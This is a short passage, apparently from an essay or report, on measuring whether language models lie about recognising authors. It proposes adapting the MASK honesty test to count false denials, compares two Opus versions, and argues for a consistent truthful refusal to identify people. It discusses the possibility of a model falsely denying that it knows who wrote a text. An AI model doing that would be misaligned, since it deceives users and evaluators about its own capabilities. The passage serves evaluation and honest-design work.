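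A more systematic check could adapt MASK, a test Anthropic already runs to measure how often a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure. For authorship, an evaluator would first find texts whose authors the model names reliably, then ask about the same texts in plain words and count how often the model denies knowing who wrote them. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on the public version of MASK, but MASK doesn't cover what a model says about its own ability to recognise people.

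Developers can have a model withhold names truthfully. The reply "I don't identify people from their writing" is accurate whether or not the model recognises the writer. This reply works best if the model gives it every time. If the model refused only when it recognised someone and otherwise answered "I don't know", each refusal would reveal that it could name the writer.
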